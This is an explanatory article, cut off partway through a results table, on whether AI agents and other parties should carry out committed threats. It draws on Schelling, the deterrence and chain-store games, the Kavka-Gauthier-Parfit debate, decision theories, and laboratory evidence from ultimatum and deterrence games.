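# Should AI Agents Follow Through on Punishments They Committed to Earlier?

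## What is a committed punishment, and why is carrying it out a problem?

A committed punishment is a harm that one party has bound itself in advance to inflict on another if the other does, or fails to do, some stated thing. Suppose a company's AI purchasing agent has told a supplier that it will cancel their contract if the next delivery is late, and the delivery is late. The contract is still profitable for the company, which is the agent's principal (the person or organisation on whose behalf an AI agent acts). Cancelling would lose that profit and would not bring the goods any sooner, so an agent that considers only what its principal can gain from now on will keep the contract. But a supplier that could foresee this had no reason to take the warning seriously, and the agent gave the warning only to get the goods delivered on time.

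The problem is much older than AI. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) gives the examples of a government that threatens massive retaliation against a small encroachment and a union that threatens a costly strike over a few cents an hour. He observed that someone making such a threat has "no incentive to carry it out either before the event or after". The threatener does have an incentive to bind itself, because the threat then gets the threatener what it wants, and a threat that works never has to be carried out. Making punishment for defiance more certain therefore makes it less likely that anyone will have to punish.

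### Threats, warnings and promises

A threat is an announcement that the speaker will harm the hearer if the hearer does, or fails to do, some particular thing. The condition may go unspoken; Schiller argues in *Is that a threat?* that even categorical and covert threats have a conditional structure. Schelling (1980) uses the word more narrowly, for the announcement of an act that the speaker would prefer not to perform when the time came. He suggests the word "warning" for cases where the speaker would have reason to perform the act anyway. In this sense, telling a trespasser that you will call the police is a warning, while telling him that you will shoot is a threat. The problem of carrying out a punishment arises with threats in Schelling's narrower sense. If lateness had made the supplier's contract worthless to the company, the purchasing agent would only have been giving a warning,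 and nobody would find the cancellation puzzling.

Promises also have a gap between when they are made and when they must be kept. Schelling notes that a kidnapper may want to release a victim who swears to stay silent, and both may search desperately for a way to make the oath binding. Companies can make binding promises because they can be sued. This liability benefits them, since nobody would lend to a company or sign a contract with it otherwise. A threatener needs a commitment that the target cannot waive, because the target wants the threat dropped, whereas someone who receives a promise can waive it but wants it kept.

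Commitment here means anything that makes an agent certain to take a later action, or more likely to take it than if it acted only on its incentives at that time. Follow-through means carrying out a threatened punishment after the target has defied the threat. A threat is credible when the target has good reason to expect follow-through. Commitment can provide that reason, but it isn't needed when the agent will clearly want to punish when the time comes.

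Threats also differ in what they are meant to achieve. Deterrence aims to stop someone from acting, while compellence, Schelling's term in *The Art of Commitment*, aims to make someone act. A driver who parks across a road is using deterrence, because anyone who comes along must then decide whether to collide. Making the parked car move is harder, because the approaching driver must be going too fast to stop. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, but a compellent threat needs a deadline, and the punishment often has to begin first and continue until the target gives way. The purchasing agent's threat falls between the two, because it is meant to make someone act by a certain date, but the agent doesn't have to do anything until that date has passed.

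Either kind of threat needs an assurance that the punishment won't follow if the target complies. "One more step and I shoot" gives the hearer a reason to stop only if stopping is safe. Similarly, a supplier gains nothing by hurrying if it expects the agent to cancel anyway.

### The deterrence game

A small game, which Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) call the deterrence game in *Credible Threats*, shows the problem in isolation. The first player either shares, which ends the game, or grabs. After a grab, the second player either accepts the smaller portion or punishes, which leaves both with nothing. The payoffs below, in dollars, come from an earlier version of their work, *Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2019).

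| Course of play | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Share | 9 | 11 |
| Grab, then Accept | 19 | 1 |
| Grab, then Punish | 0 | 0 |

Before play begins, the second player would like to threaten to punish a grab. Game theorists can check whether the threat is credible by backward induction, which means reasoning from the last decision to the first. After a grab, the second player gets 1 by accepting and 0 by punishing, so a player who cares only about the money accepts. The first player can work this out in advance and expect 9 from sharing or 19 from grabbing. The first player therefore grabs, because the threat is empty.

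The game also has a second, weaker solution. A Nash equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only their own plan. In one equilibrium, the first player grabs and the second accepts. In another, the first player shares and the second plans to punish any grab. The first player would get nothing by grabbing, and the second loses nothing by planning to punish because no grab occurs. This second equilibrium is weaker because the second player would abandon the plan if the first player did grab.

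Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out solutions of this kind. It requires each player's plan to be the best available from every decision point onward, including points that play never reaches. After a grab, the only remaining choice is between accepting, which yields 1, and punishing, which yields 0. Punishing therefore fails the requirement, and the game's one subgame-perfect equilibrium is grabbing and accepting. The economist Reinhard Selten introduced the concept in 1965. Kamiński (2017) remarks that Schelling's notion of an incredible threat was intuitive but had proved hard to formalize.

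Whether a threat works depends on whether the target expects it to be carried out. In the deterrence game the target has no reason to expect this, so the threat fails even though punishing would lower the first player's payoff by 19 and the second player's by only 1. Schelling rejected the common assumption that a threat is plausible when it would hurt the target more than the threatener. A threat to ram an old car with a new one, for example, can work if the other driver believes it. In lecture notes, the political scientist Branislav Slantchev (2014) also set out to disprove this assumption.

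### How much follow-through deterrence needs

Certainty is more than the second player needs. Let *q* be the chance, in the first player's estimate, that punishment follows a grab. Grabbing is then worth 19 × (1 − *q*) on average and sharing is worth 9, so a first player who cares about average winnings shares when *q* is above 10/19, or about 53%. In general, if the first player gets *a* by sharing and *b* by grabbing unpunished, deterrence needs

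*q* > (*b* − *a*) / *b*.

The top of the fraction is what the first player could gain by grabbing, and the bottom is what punishment would take away after a grab. Because *q* is the first player's belief, a second player who would always punish but cannot show it gains nothing from this.

Whether the second player should want to be bound in the first place depends on how likely the threat is to deter the first player. Without a commitment, the first player grabs and the second gets 1. With a binding commitment to punish, the second player gets 11 if the threat deters and 0 if it does not. If *d* is the chance that it deters, the expected payoff from committing is 11 × *d*, so committing is better when *d* is above 1/11, or about 9%.

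A truly binding threat can still fail if the message doesn't arrive, or if the target doesn't believe it, misjudges the threatener's payoffs or makes a mistake. Schelling relaxed his own assumption of perfect rationality to allow for such cases. The 9% figure also assumes that making a threat binding doesn't reduce the threatener's payoff and that a first player who shared is never punished. Wrongly punishing players who shared would raise the figure.

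A second player can lose less after a grab by committing to punish only some of the time. If bound to punish with probability *q*, the player still keeps 1 − *q* on average after a grab, and comes out ahead when *d* exceeds *q* / (10 + *q*). At *q* = 10/19, which is just enough to deter, this threshold is 1/20, compared with 1/11 for certain punishment. The lower threshold helps only if the target knows *q* and calculates as carefully as the threatener does, because a target who even slightly underestimates *q* will not be deterred.

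Dufwenberg and colleagues used five versions of the game, always dividing 20 dollars and always letting the first player gain 10 by grabbing. The two formulas give these thresholds for them:

| Share | Grab, then Accept | Follow-through needed to deter | Chance of deterring above which binding pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 11) | (19, 1) | 53% | 9% |
| (8, 12) | (18, 2) | 56% | 17% |
| (7, 13) | (17, 3) | 59% | 23% |
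| (6, 14) | (16, 4) | 63% | 29% |
| (5, 15) | (15, 5) | 67% | 33% |

Further down the table, the second player gives up more by punishing and the first player has less to lose, so a threat must be more believable and more effective to be worth committing to.

### The chain-store paradox

A purchasing agent usually deals with many suppliers, so it might cancel one contract as a lesson to the rest. Selten showed in 1978 that the obvious argument for punishing one party to deter others fails. In his example, a chain store has a branch in each of twenty towns. In one town after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop, having seen what happened in the earlier towns. If the rival enters, the store can tolerate it or start a price war that hurts both. Each town taken alone has the same structure as the deterrence game, with entry as the grab and the price war as the punishment.

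Backward induction begins in the twentieth town. No later rivals remain to deter, so the store tolerates entry there, and the last rival enters. In the nineteenth town, a price war would cost money and could not change what happens in the twentieth, so the store tolerates entry again. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) points out the strange implication that even if the store had fought every previous rival, the next one would still confidently expect it to tolerate entry. Selten thought that a sensible store would fight early on and that well-informed people would not follow the theory, so he called the result a paradox.

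The induction's weak point is its assumption that the store's loss from fighting is common knowledge, meaning that every rival knows the store loses by fighting, knows that the others know it, and so on. Robert Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, proposed that players attach probabilities to one another's later choices. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, then worked out what happens when rivals are slightly unsure that the store loses by fighting.

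In their model, the store is almost certainly ordinary, losing 1 by fighting and nothing by tolerating entry, but there is a small chance that it is tough and enjoys fighting. A rival gets nothing by staying out. In their worked example, it gains 1/2 from peaceful entry and loses 1/2 in a price war. An ordinary store that tolerates one entry reveals that it is ordinary, and every later rival enters. It therefore fights to keep rivals unsure while enough towns remain, and rivals who foresee this stay out. With *n* towns left, including the rival's own, a rival stays out if the chance that the store is tough exceeds (1/2)ⁿ.

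That condition is easy to meet. If rivals initially think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the store is tough, those in the first eleven of twenty towns stay out, and the rival in the twelfth enters. An ordinary store then has about a one in four chance of fighting, and if it does, the rivals' estimate that it is tough rises from 1/1000 to 1/256. Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with the point that reputation can work even when every rival knows the store is ordinary, as long as the rivals are unsure whether the others know it.

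Milgrom and Roberts found the same pattern with a different kind of doubt. In their model, rivals think there is a small chance that the store follows a simple rule, either always fighting or always tolerating entry, whatever it costs. Even as that chance approaches zero, the store can still deter entry by fighting, although price wars become vanishingly rare. Someone dealing with software could easily have the same doubt, since much software does follow simple rules.

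Reputation changes the payoff from punishing. The store that fights in the third town loses money there but protects more in later towns, so following through is in its interest at the time. In Schelling's terms, its threat has become a warning. The effect depends on future encounters, and it fades over the last few. Kreps and Wilson also found that if a store discounts later profits heavily enough, it doesn't fight the first rival to enter. Reputation deters later rivals only if they hear about the price war.

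### Three sources of commitment

Reputation is one of three broad ways to give a threatener an incentive to carry out its threat. Another is for outsiders to bind it. Schelling imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants it for $16,000. The buyer bets a third party $5,000, in an enforceable contract, that he won't pay more than $16,000, and shows the seller the contract. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale.

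Such a penalty only needs to be larger than the gain from backing down. In the deterrence game, the second player gets $1 more by accepting a grab than by punishing it, so a forfeit for accepting must exceed $1 to make punishing the better choice. With a forfeit of 50 cents, the player would still accept and end up slightly poorer. But third parties can bargain too. The house seller could offer the holder of the bet a small sum to cancel it, and the holder would do well to take it, because otherwise there will be no forfeit to collect. Schelling's remedy is to bet with so many people that getting them all to negotiate would cost too much.

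Delegation is another form of outside binding, and the one closest to the purchasing agent's situation. A principal can send a representative who cannot change their instructions, and let the other side see those instructions. Pleading with the agent is then useless to the supplier, because the agent has no authority to relent. This works only while the supplier cannot reach the principal, since a supplier that can call the company's head of purchasing will do that instead.

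Reputation, the second source, explains why an insurance company can threaten a lawsuit more convincingly than a private motorist can. Everybody knows the company has other accidents to settle. Schelling also suggests dividing a threat that is too large to be believed into smaller ones. A donor government may not be taken seriously if it threatens to end all aid over a misuse of funds, but it can show that it will follow through by cutting the aid a little after each small misuse, at a loss it can tolerate. A purchasing agent could likewise deduct something for each late day and cancel only as a last step.

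The remaining source is the threatener's disposition to punish whether or not punishing benefits it. Schelling takes his illustration from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, in which the London police leave a chemist alone because he carries explosives and they believe he would set them off even though he would die too. The explosives would not protect him if the police did not believe this about his character.

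Ordinary anger can have the same effect on a smaller scale, and Dufwenberg and colleagues have added it to the deterrence game. In their model, frustration is the gap between what a player expected and the best that the player can still get. A frustrated player counts the other's winnings as a personal loss, multiplied by the frustration and by θ, a measure of how prone the player is to anger. Suppose the second player expected the first to share, and so expected 11. After a grab, the first player gets 19 and the second can get at most 1, so the frustration is 10. Accepting is then worth 1 − (θ × 10 × 19) and punishing is worth 0, so the second player punishes whenever θ is above 1/190. If the same player had expected a grab, they would feel no frustration and would accept. A threat that leads the second player to expect sharing therefore also creates the anger that would make that player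 carry it out after a grab, an effect that money alone cannot explain. Laboratory evidence from Dufwenberg and colleagues supports this account.

A disposition can't be adopted only for the disputes where it helps. Schelling says that pretending to be vengeful is probably easiest for those who really are, and a truly vengeful agent will remain so in disputes where punishing is foolish. He thought it wasn't worth a government becoming fanatical in order to be believed. A developer faces a similar choice when training or programming an agent to punish defiance, since the agent will bring that tendency to every negotiation it enters.

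Once a threat has failed, both sides would like to undo the commitment, whatever its source, because the supplier wants to keep its customer and the company wants its profit. They may disagree about how to undo it, since one way preserves the threatener's reputation and another ruins it. A target that can see in advance how the threatener might excuse itself will take the threat less seriously, so Schelling advises leaving as little as possible to judgement and basing the terms on visible acts and fixed limits, even arbitrary ones. The purchasing agent should therefore state the hour by which the delivery must arrive, with no exception for reasonable efforts. Letting the agent consider whether a storm excuses a delay would weaken the threat, but without that freedom it will cancel a profitable contract because of the weather.

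## Is it rational or right to carry out a threat that has already failed?

Much of the philosophical work on failed threats comes from the Cold War debate about nuclear weapons. Frederick Kroon's *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* describes how strategists in the 1950s came to hold that seriously threatening a full-scale nuclear exchange could be rational, even though the exchange itself would be suicidal and so irrational. Once a country's cities have been destroyed, retaliating cannot save them. Philosophers disagree about whether the country's earlier threat still gives it a reason to retaliate, and about whether retaliating would be morally permissible.

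### Kavka's paradoxes

Gregory Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. Spies or leaks would probably expose a bluff, so the nation must really intend to do it. It also knows that retaliating after an attack would kill many millions of innocent people, and that the fallout might end the human race. Kavka calls this a special deterrent situation, which has four conditions:

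- The agent probably has to intend to harm innocent people if it is to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence.
- That intention would very likely deter the offence.
- The threatened harm is roughly as large as the harm of the offence, or smaller.
- If the offence happened anyway, the agent would have conclusive moral reasons not to carry out the threat.

Kavka thought that few real situations meet all four, because bluffing usually has a good chance of working. He then adds the moral assumption that when enormous harm and serious injustice are at stake, the agent should do whatever has the best expected results, as long as this brings at most a small risk of committing an inherently evil act. He includes the last clause for people who believe that some acts, such as deliberately killing the innocent, are wrong whatever the consequences.

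Kavka derives three paradoxes from this. One is that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to act on. This contradicts what he calls the Wrongful Intentions Principle, that intending to do what one knows to be wrong is itself wrong. The principle seems to cover conditional intentions too, since a man who fully intends to kill his neighbour at the next insult is nearly as bad as a killer, even if the insult never comes. Kavka replies that an intention normally matters only because of the act it leads to, but a deterrent intention also has its own effect on what other people do. If it deters them, the occasion for the act never arises. Someone can also want to have such an intention without wanting to carry it out.

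Another paradox is that a rational and morally good agent cannot intend to carry out the threat, even though forming that intention would be right. An agent can rationally intend to do something only if it sees sufficient reason to do it, and this agent sees conclusive reasons not to. A vengeful agent could form the intention. Kavka concludes that a good agent may have to try to become a worse one, perhaps through re-education. Strategists had already suggested handing the decision to a person eager to punish or to an automatic machine, and Kavka adds that one's own altered future self could serve the same purpose. An agent that is already vengeful enough to deter others might even do wrong by becoming less vengeful.

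The philosopher Thomas Nagel called the idea of justifiably sacrificing one's integrity incoherent, since a justified choice would preserve it. Kavka replies that people can lose virtue without doing anything wrong at the time, by starting a process that later makes them worse people.

David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, accepts Kavka's verdicts and sees no contradiction in them. Forming the intention to retaliate and actually retaliating are separate acts at different times, so the first can be right and the second wrong. Lewis likewise sees no need for a single verdict on the missile crews who stand ready to retaliate, since they both protect their country and are prepared to commit a massacre. On this view, someone whose threat has failed should not carry it out. Lewis also thinks the paradox has nothing to do with the nuclear deterrence the United States actually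 practised.

### Gauthier's 1984 argument

The moral philosopher David Gauthier defended retaliation in a 1984 article, *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality*. Duncan MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, sets out its reasoning in detail, and its main line runs as follows:

1. A rational agent does what best serves its aims, allowing for how likely each outcome is.
2. Adopting an intention is something an agent can do, so the same standard applies to it.
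3. When only a sincere intention to retaliate is likely to prevent an attack, adopting that intention can serve the agent's aims best.
4. In that case, adopting it is rational.
5. An agent cannot rationally intend to do something that it would be irrational to do.
6. So if the attack comes anyway, in the circumstances the agent foresaw, retaliating is rational, even though it now only makes matters worse.

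Much of the dispute is about step 5. Kavka accepts it but reasons in the opposite direction. Because retaliating would be irrational, he argues, a rational agent cannot simply decide to intend it. Lewis rejects the step and allows that it can be rational to commit oneself to behaving irrationally. Gauthier replies that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the actions it requires. Lewis answers that he is judging the policy and the actions separately.

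Mark Vorobej raised another objection in 1986, which MacIntosh develops. Even if an act inherits its rationality from the disposition behind it, the best disposition changes once an attack has happened. Before the attack, it is best to be disposed to retaliate because this may deter the attacker. Afterward there is nothing left to deter, so it is best to be disposed not to retaliate. An agent that always acts on the best available disposition would therefore not retaliate. Since the agent can foresee this, step 5 implies that it cannot form the intention to retaliate.

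Gauthier argues that the agent allowed for the chance of failure when it adopted the disposition to retaliate, and that a disposition it would drop once deterrence failed could not deter anyone. MacIntosh agrees that it would help the agent if retaliation were rational, but objects that this doesn't make it rational.

### The 1994 revision

Ten years later, in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier gave up much of the argument. He still believed a rational agent should sometimes do what no longer benefits it, and he illustrated this with another of Kavka's cases, the toxin puzzle. A rich donor will give you a million dollars at midnight if you sincerely intend, at that moment, to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin would make you ill for a day. By morning you either have the money or you don't, so drinking gains you nothing. Kavka thought drinking would be irrational, so a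 rational person would find it hard to form the intention. Gauthier thought it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin", because forming the intention and then drinking leaves you far better off than never forming it.

His new test applies this comparison to any earlier commitment. The agent estimates how well its life will go if it now keeps the commitment, and how well it would have gone if it had made no such commitment. If its life will go at least as well by keeping the commitment, the agent should keep it. Otherwise the commitment has proved foolish, and the agent should do whatever is best from now on.

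This comparison is with making no commitment, not with making the best one. A buyer who offers $100 for something the seller would have sold for $50 should still pay the $100 after receiving it, if it is worth that much to him. If buyers reneged whenever they found they had offered too much, nobody would trust their offers.

Gauthier uses two stories about farmers to show how the test separates assurances from threats. In one, adapted from David Hume, a farmer's crops ripen a week before his neighbour's. The neighbour will help him only if he expects help in return, but the first farmer is about to sell his farm and move to Florida, so his local reputation no longer matters to him. In the other, two farmers share a lane to the public road, and one stops helping to maintain it because he expects the other to do all the work. The second farmer has threatened to let the lane decay, although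 he needs it too. The table shows how each situation looks to the farmer who made the commitment when the time comes to keep it.

| Commitment | Had he made none | If he keeps it | If he breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance of help, after the neighbour has helped | Harvests alone (worst) | Both help (second best) | Gets help and gives none (best) |
| Threat to let the lane decay, after the neighbour has stopped work | Maintains it alone (second best) | Nobody maintains it (worst) | Maintains it alone (second best) |

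The farmer loses something by keeping the assurance, but he is still better off than if he had never given it. If he carries out the threat, he is worse off than if he had never made it. This is because a person has to keep this kind of assurance only if it has worked, but has to carry out a threat only if it has failed. Gauthier concluded that carrying out an isolated threat is normally irrational. A rational agent that knows this can't sincerely make one.

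He also saw that the test rules out some useful assurances. Suppose that mutual help has an 80% chance of being worth 8 to the farmer and a 20% chance of being worth 0, while harvesting alone is worth 5. Promising to help is worth 6.4 on average, which is more than he would get alone. But if help turns out to be worth 0, keeping the promise will leave him with nothing when he could have had 5, so under the test he should break it. He can therefore sincerely offer to help only if things turn out well. That offer is worth 8 to the neighbour, who can get 9 by refusing, so the neighbour refuses.

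Returning to the 1984 view would solve this problem, because the farmer would then keep any promise that had been a good bet when he made it. Gauthier rejects this solution because once a threat has failed, the threatener has learnt that making it was a mistake, and carrying it out would ignore that.

### Policies and apocalyptic threats

Some threats pass the 1994 test as parts of a general policy. Gauthier's example is a firm that retaliates whenever a competitor cuts prices. A single retaliation may lose the firm money, even counting the benefit to its reputation. The firm should still retaliate if doing so leaves it better off than it would have been without the policy.

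In the deterrence game, compared with never threatening, the second player gains 10 when a threat works and loses 1 by carrying out a threat that has failed. Carrying out a failed threat doesn't pass the test when judged alone, but it passes easily as part of a policy whose threats only occasionally fail, because one success offsets ten failures.

Gauthier makes an exception for apocalyptic threats, which would bring disaster on the threatener if carried out. No policy could bring enough benefit to outweigh that disaster, so a rational agent cannot sincerely make such a threat, however unlikely it is to fail. This rules out threatening suicidal nuclear retaliation, the case that started the debate. Gauthier adds that threat policies may make sense only against people who are not fully rational, since a rational target might adopt a policy of resisting threats.

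MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, objects that this caution requires an agent facing near-certain attack to give up a threat that would almost certainly prevent it, in order to avoid a small chance of having to do something ruinous. The 1984 theory might be better if we judge theories by how well an agent can expect its life to go.

MacIntosh also finds an inconsistency in the 1994 theory. An agent could arrange to be brainwashed into wanting to retaliate. Under the theory, the agent should do this because the new desire would prevent an attack, but should not do it because it would produce an irrational intention.

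### The threat-fulfiller and the threat-ignorer

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Derek Parfit tests Gauthier's views on a case with two committed agents. You and I are alone on a desert island, and each of us can see what the other is disposed to do. You become a threat-fulfiller and regularly threaten to explode a bomb, hoping to make me your slave. My only way to stay free is to become a threat-ignorer, which is reasonable because you can see that threatening me is useless. Then, in a momentary lapse, you threaten to blow us both up unless I give you a coconut.

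Suppose you threaten to explode a bomb that would kill us both unless I give you a coconut. On Gauthier's early view, I should refuse, because I had good reason to become someone who ignores threats. Gauthier once accepted this conclusion. By the same reasoning, if you had good reason to become someone who carries out threats, you should explode the bomb after I refuse, even though this kills you and gains you nothing.

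Gauthier later replied that people need not keep a disposition that has clearly failed to make their lives go better. Parfit therefore changes the story so that I would have died some time ago, perhaps by obeying a fatal order, if I hadn't become a threat-ignorer. My disposition has then been good for me on the whole, even if it kills me today, so on Gauthier's revised view I should still refuse to hand over the coconut. Parfit adds that a rescue party has just landed, so giving in no longer risks a life of slavery. It is hard to see why the disposition's past usefulness gives me a reason to act on it now and die.

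Parfit was answering a different paper by Gauthier, but the 1994 test gives the same result for my policy, because I am better off having had the policy and dying now than I would have been without it. The test deals better with your side of the case. Exploding the bomb carries out an apocalyptic threat, and your policy's past benefits cannot outweigh your death unless the policy had kept you alive until now.

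Gauthier could say instead that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it is useful. I would then hand over the coconut. But the farmer's willingness to return help stops being useful to him once the neighbour has helped, so Gauthier would lose his argument for keeping assurances. Parfit concludes that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it.

Parfit supports this with a case from Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe, and the man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so threats no longer work on him. While drugged, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking the drug was rational, but it is very hard to believe that burning the manuscripts was. For the same reason, Parfit rejects Gauthier's claim that a deterrent policy requires the acts that follow from it. He argues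 that the policy requires only the intention, and that the acts are unwelcome side effects.

### MacIntosh's reply: changing what one wants

MacIntosh agrees that Gauthier's argument fails but still thinks retaliating can be rational. In his view, both sides wrongly assume that the agent's preferences stay the same. Suppose a nation wants to minimize harm to everyone. The best way to do that may be to change its preferences, so that it wants retaliation above all else if someone attacks and minimal harm otherwise. An enemy who can see the new preference has good reason not to attack. If the enemy attacks anyway, the nation will want most to retaliate, and it will have no reason to change back.

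This avoids what MacIntosh calls the reversion problem, which he finds in both of Gauthier's theories. Under both, an agent judges its intentions by a fixed set of desires, so once an intention has had its effect on the other side, the agent can better satisfy those desires by dropping it. Lewis and Kavka had both considered giving the agent a desire to retaliate, but doubted that acting on it would be rational, because it would conflict with everything else the agent wanted. MacIntosh would instead revise the agent's whole set of preferences, so that nothing outranks retaliation once an attack has happened. He argues that a fully rational agent would not need hypnosis or drugs for this, because its desires would change when changing them was useful, much as its beliefs change with new evidence.

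MacIntosh's nation would still hold back if it learnt that no threat could have influenced this attacker. Its new preference concerns only attackers whom a threat had some chance of deterring, so it would have no reason to retaliate.

MacIntosh does not discuss Parfit's island, but his view extends to it. If a threat-ignorer has truly come to prefer defiance to survival, he acts rationally, by his own present standards, when he refuses the coconut. Parfit could answer that this only redescribes the useful disposition, and that the man still dies over a coconut. They disagree about whether present desires are the final standard of how well someone's life is going. MacIntosh assumes they are, so anyone who thinks people can be badly mistaken in what they most want will find his solution hard to accept.

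### Choosing a plan or a policy

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen presents a theory of resolute choice, which changes how an agent treats its earlier plans but not what it prefers. A resolute agent chooses the plan that looks best at the outset and then follows it, even where it would choose differently if it had made no plan. McClennen compares it with a sophisticated agent, which foresees that it would abandon a plan and so either avoids the plan or spends resources to bind itself. The resolute agent avoids both losses. In the toxin puzzle, it would drink the toxin and collect the million dollars.

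Resolute choice favours carrying out a failed threat if threatening and punishing was the best plan at the start. But McClennen defends resoluteness on the grounds that resolute agents do better, and after a failed threat the resolute agent does worse than a sophisticated one who never threatened. Other philosophers doubt that having made a plan is enough to outweigh the agent's present reasons. Michael Bratman, whose theory of action gives plans a central place, disagrees with Gauthier even about the toxin case.

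Two more recent theories go further in judging policies instead of single acts. In updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent follows the policy with the best expected results, judged by what it knew before it learnt what situation it was in. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out a similar theory in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). Their agent treats its choice as the output of a decision procedure. When it considers the effects of that output, it includes whatever other people do because they predicted it.

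Either theory can recommend carrying out a failed threat without any outside commitment. In the deterrence game, let *s* be the chance that the first player shares when facing someone who would punish, and *t* the chance when facing someone who would accept. A policy of punishing is worth 11*s* on average, and a policy of accepting is worth 11*t* + (1 − *t*). Punishing is the better policy when

11*s* > 1 + 10*t*.

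If the first player never shares with someone who would accept, *t* is 0 and *s* only has to exceed 1/11, as with a binding commitment. If the first player cannot tell who would accept and who would not, *s* equals *t* and the condition cannot hold. On these theories, an agent should carry out a failed threat only if its willingness to do so had a good enough chance of changing the target's behaviour.

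Critics object that the agent already knows which situation it is in. William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), imagines a choice between two boxes. Taking the left box sets off a bomb and burns you to death, while taking the right box costs $100. An almost infallible predictor put the bomb in the left box because it predicted that you would take the right one, and it wrote a note telling you so. Functional decision theory recommends the left box, because people who would take it almost never find a bomb in it. Defenders reply that such people do better on average, but that doesn't help the person looking at the bomb, who is in much the same position as Parfit's threat-ignorer.

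It is also often unclear when another person's guess counts as a prediction of one's decision procedure. A neighbour who judges a farmer by his face may guess accurately without working through the farmer's reasoning. Whether these theories favour carrying out the threat can depend on how one describes such a guess.

### The right to threaten and the right to punish

An act can serve someone's aims and still be wrong. In *Nuclear Intentions*, Gerald Dworkin discusses people, such as Anthony Kenny, who argue that deterrence is wrong because using nuclear weapons is wrong. Kenny argues that deterrence is immoral because it involves a conditional intention to kill innocent people. Someone who accepts this should neither make the threat nor carry it out. Kavka replied that Kenny relies on the Wrongful Intentions Principle in the kind of case where it is most doubtful.

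The philosopher Warren Quinn argues in the other direction, from a permissible threat to a permissible punishment, in *The Right to Threaten and the Right to Punish* (1985). Most theories first justify punishment and then allow people to threaten it. Quinn starts from the idea that people may protect themselves from serious wrongs by making those wrongs dangerous to commit, for example by putting spikes on a wall. He then imagines automatic devices that detect a wrong and then inflict a fixed harm on the wrongdoer, with no further decision by anyone. He argues that setting up these devices is another form of self-protection if they are accurate, the harm is not excessive and everyone knows about them. On his view, a person who commits the wrong anyway cannot complain that the device violates their rights.

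Quinn finally replaces the devices with people. If the wrongdoer has no complaint against the machine's punishment, he argues, they have none against the same punishment from a person who threatened it for the same protective reason. One objection is that a person can still decide not to punish, whereas nobody can stop the machine. When the person decides, punishing the wrongdoer can no longer prevent this wrong. Someone who shares Lewis's view will say that each decision needs its own justification, and that a right to set up the device doesn't settle whether a person may later choose to do what the device would have done.

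Even if the derivation succeeds, it shows only that the threatener has a right to punish. A person may have a right to do something and no good reason to do it, so Quinn's conclusion is compatible with Gauthier's 1994 view that carrying out an isolated threat is irrational. The right is also limited to punishing wrongdoers, and to threats that protect people from wrongs. It therefore does not cover nuclear retaliation against civilians or a robber's threat. In less obvious cases, one first needs to know what counts as coercion.

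The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein sets a stricter condition. In *A Contractarian Argument Against the Death Penalty* (2006), she argues that rational people would agree to live under a penal threat only if each of them could expect to do better under the system than without it, even if they turned out to be one of those it punishes. A prison sentence can meet this condition, since the offender has also benefited from living in a safer society, but execution cannot, however well it deters. Gauthier's 1994 test is similar, but he asks whether the threatener is better off for having made the threat, while Finkelstein asks whether the person punished is better off for having lived under it.

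## Do people carry out the punishments they threaten?

Many people will pay to punish someone they expect never to deal with again. The standard evidence is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. A rejection leaves both with nothing, so a responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but real responders often refuse. *The strategy versus the direct-response method* (Brandts and Charness, 2011) describes an experiment by Oxoby and McLeish in which the sum was 10 and the average offer was 3.74. Responders accepted about three quarters of all offers, but only slightly more than a tenth of the offers of 3, and none of the offers of 1 or 2. In smaller ultimatum games that Güth and colleagues ran, responders rejected 44% of unequal proposals.

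These responders had not threatened anyone, so their rejections show a willingness to punish but not whether announcing a punishment makes it more likely. Dufwenberg and colleagues summarize two ultimatum experiments in which responders could communicate before receiving an offer. Croson and colleagues found that responders who threatened to reject low offers received higher offers and were more likely to reject low ones. In Rankin's experiment, responders could only request an amount. Higher requests led to higher offers, but responders also rejected offers more often when they could make requests.

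### Threats in the deterrence game

The most detailed evidence comes from Dufwenberg and colleagues' experiment with the deterrence game. They recruited 294 people at Virginia Tech. Each person played 20 rounds in the same role, as either the first or the second player, with randomly changing partners, and was paid the winnings from one randomly chosen round. In half of the sessions, the second player could send the first player any message of up to 140 characters that did not identify the sender.

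Half of the rounds used the deterrence game, with five different costs of punishing. The rest used a longer version in which the first player had to grab twice before the second could respond, and the second player could send a message only after the first grab. The experimenters counted a message as a threat if it conveyed an intention to punish, and 54% of messages did.

| | After a threat | After any other message |
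|---|---|---|
| Deterrence game: first player shared | 66% | 46% |
| Deterrence game: second player punished a grab | 43% | 18% |
| Longer game: first player then shared | 55% | 34% |
| Longer game: second player punished the second grab | 43% | 23% |

In the deterrence game, first players defied 137 of 401 threats, and second players carried out 59 of those 137. People whose threats were defied backed down more often than not, but they still punished more than twice as often as people who had written something other than a threat.

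Willingness to punish fell steeply as punishing became more expensive. These are the results for the deterrence game, with all kinds of message counted together:

| Cost of punishing | Shared, no messages allowed | Shared, messages allowed | Punished a grab, no messages allowed | Punished a grab, messages allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
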